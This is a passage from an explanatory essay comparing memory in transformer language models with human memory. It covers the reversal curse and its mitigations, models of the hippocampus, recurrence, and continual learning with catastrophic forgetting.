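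People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards than forwards. Psychologists explain many failures of recall by the encoding specificity principle, that a cue helps only as far as it overlaps with what the person stored at the time. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) applies this principle to attention. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human case in which recall in the reverse direction fails as completely as it does in language models.

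Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the problem:

- *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal test on which Llama scored 0%.
- Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions while keeping names intact.
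- Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, hid parts of each fact and trained models to fill them in. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from near zero to between 17% and 100%, depending on the test and the model.

The last of these methods worked only if training sometimes hid the name that the reversed question asked for. Otherwise accuracy fell to zero. Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared activations for facts and their reversals. In one type of model, a probe using the difference between two facts' activations could not distinguish a fact and its reversal from two unrelated facts. The model seems to have stored the fact and its reversal separately, although the probe could have missed a more complicated connection.

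Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept ordinary next-token training and added only uninformative sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", with no reversed facts. A model with a billion parameters went from near zero to 50% on reversed questions. They also proved that this can work in a simplified one-layer transformer. Gradient descent, the usual training method, tends towards solutions that are simple in a certain mathematical sense. Once the network has to connect each name to itself, the simplest solution also connects the husband back to the wife. The proof assumes that the network encodes "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", which is at best roughly true of real models.

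The reversal curse matters for whether models have beliefs. If a model's weights connect a title to its composer but not the composer to the title, the model can use the stored fact to name the composer but not to name the title, which suggests a weak kind of belief. When the same fact is in the context window, the model can use it to answer both questions. In controlled tests, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) likewise found that models can generalise better from information in the context than from the same information in further training.

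Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, connect the problem with an old discovery about rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but rushed to the right places when they were hungry or thirsty later. They had learned where the food and water were before they had any use for them. In some experiments, damage to the hippocampus and nearby regions impaired this kind of learning.

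The researchers trained small transformers on 20,000 facts and the reversals of all but 200 of them. The transformers almost never got the missing reversals right, but they did very well when the researchers put the original fact back into the context window along with some irrelevant text. They had to learn to use such reminders, and without training examples that contained a fact together with its reversal, they got only about 12% right. The researchers also always included the relevant text among the reminders, whereas a person has to find the right memory unaided.

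### Loops and spontaneous activity

Dehaene and Naccache describe two further differences. In the brain, loops between areas of the cortex, and between the cortex and the thalamus, can keep information active, whereas information passes through a transformer's layers in one direction. The brain is also active when nothing is happening around it, while a model computes only in response to an input. Because of these differences and the model's lack of lasting memories, they think it probably has no sense of being the same self over time.

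The researchers qualify the point about loops in two ways. First, successive layers can carry out successive steps. When Claude calculated 3² − 2 internally, for example, "nine" appeared in the J-space before "seven". Second, each token a model writes becomes part of its next input. When the researchers ask a model to talk to itself, it produces a stream of words that partly resembles a wandering mind.

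The loop through the output is narrower than the loops in the brain. Each layer can use what the layers below it computed at earlier positions, so much of the model's internal state carries over from token to token. But a result that first appears in a high layer can reach the lowest layers only through the token the model writes. This helps explain why models have trouble with the cups, because a model that runs out of layers has to write down its progress. In one case, Qwen 3.5 30B tried this by listing the swaps one by one and reached its length limit at number 817.

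### Transformers and models of the hippocampus

The transformer has a close mathematical relationship to some models of the hippocampus, although nobody designed it to resemble the brain. In *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021) trained a modified transformer to predict what a walker would see next. Suppose the walker sees a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig. One step west should lead back to the cat. The network can predict this the first time only if it has learned that the four moves cancel out. Some of its states became active at regularly spaced places, like grid cells. These are neurons near the hippocampus that help animals keep track of where they are.

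The researchers also compared attention with the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, an existing model of the hippocampus and the surrounding cortex. In simplified form, the two retrieve information as follows:

hippocampal model: result = sum of (query · memory) × memory

attention: result = sum of (share of attention) × value

Human memory and a model's attention both give more weight to whatever matches the cue better. The main difference is that attention uses the softmax, which favours the best matches more strongly.

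Whittington and colleagues stress that they base their claim on this mathematical relationship, not on the resemblance to grid cells. They had to change the transformer to produce the grid-like cells, making it calculate each position from the previous position and the walker's last move. This is a form of recurrence, so the most brain-like part of the network came from an addition that standard language models lack.

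Some researchers have also proposed which parts of a model correspond to which parts of the brain. Gershman and colleagues suggest that the brain stores keys in and around the hippocampus and values in the neocortex. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) compares attention to the hippocampus and the feed-forward layers to the cortex. If either is right, transformers have a counterpart to how people retrieve memories, but still not to how people keep them.

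### Adding lasting memory

The simplest way to give a model lasting memory is to let it save notes in a file and read them later. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested this on 97 tasks without changing the weights. Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without a memory, 10.3% with stored experience and 17.0% with stored instructions. It succeeded in 28.9% with a memory that a Claude Sonnet model had built. The content of the notes can therefore matter more than having a memory. To benefit from a note, the system must also retrieve it when it is relevant, such as a note about the ladder when someone needs to reach the roof.

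Another approach is to keep training the model while people use it. *CLaaS* (2026) updates the weights from feedback and rehearses stored experiences, much as the hippocampus is thought to reactivate memories for the cortex. The main danger is still catastrophic forgetting, which according to the paper tends to be worse in larger models. O'Neill and colleagues found that whether their model kept an earlier fact depended on the data they used to teach it later facts, regardless of the training method.

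*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of this forgetting to a small part of the network, the output parameters for tokens that rarely appear in the new text. A common training method, Adam, changes each parameter by roughly

change = learning rate × average gradient / (√(average squared gradient) + ε)

The gradient measures how the loss responds to the parameter, and ε is normally a tiny constant. When a token hardly appears in the new text, the gradient is small, but Adam divides it by a number that is also small, so the parameter can still drift a long way. Raising ε for the output parameters alone removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven stable set-ups. Combining this with rehearsal of old text removed about 80% in one of them. Correcting the parameters after training recovered less than 5%, so the protection has to be applied during training.

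Developers also have a practical reason to keep the weights fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning during use is losing certification, not the computing time. Test results, safety reviews and outside approvals apply to one exact set of weights. If the weights changed during use, nobody could be sure that the earlier checks still applied.

### Prediction or engineering?

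Language models lack lasting memory mostly because of how they are engineered. Pretraining stores facts in the weights by predicting text, and developers choose to stop it before release, partly because they cannot yet continue it safely. Models lack loops because of the transformer's design, since recurrent networks can also learn to predict the next token. If predictive processing is right, the brain also combines prediction with loops and constant activity of its own. A model is inactive between requests because of how the software runs it, and a program could keep feeding a model its own output.

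The reversal curse has more to do with prediction. A system that learns only what improves its predictions will tend to store a fact in the form those predictions require, and the rats in the maze suggest that animals are less limited in this way. But even here the prediction objective is only part of the cause, because Ma and colleagues reduced the problem by changing only the training data. They tested this on a small model with simple facts, so it is unclear how well it would work in the much larger models most people use.
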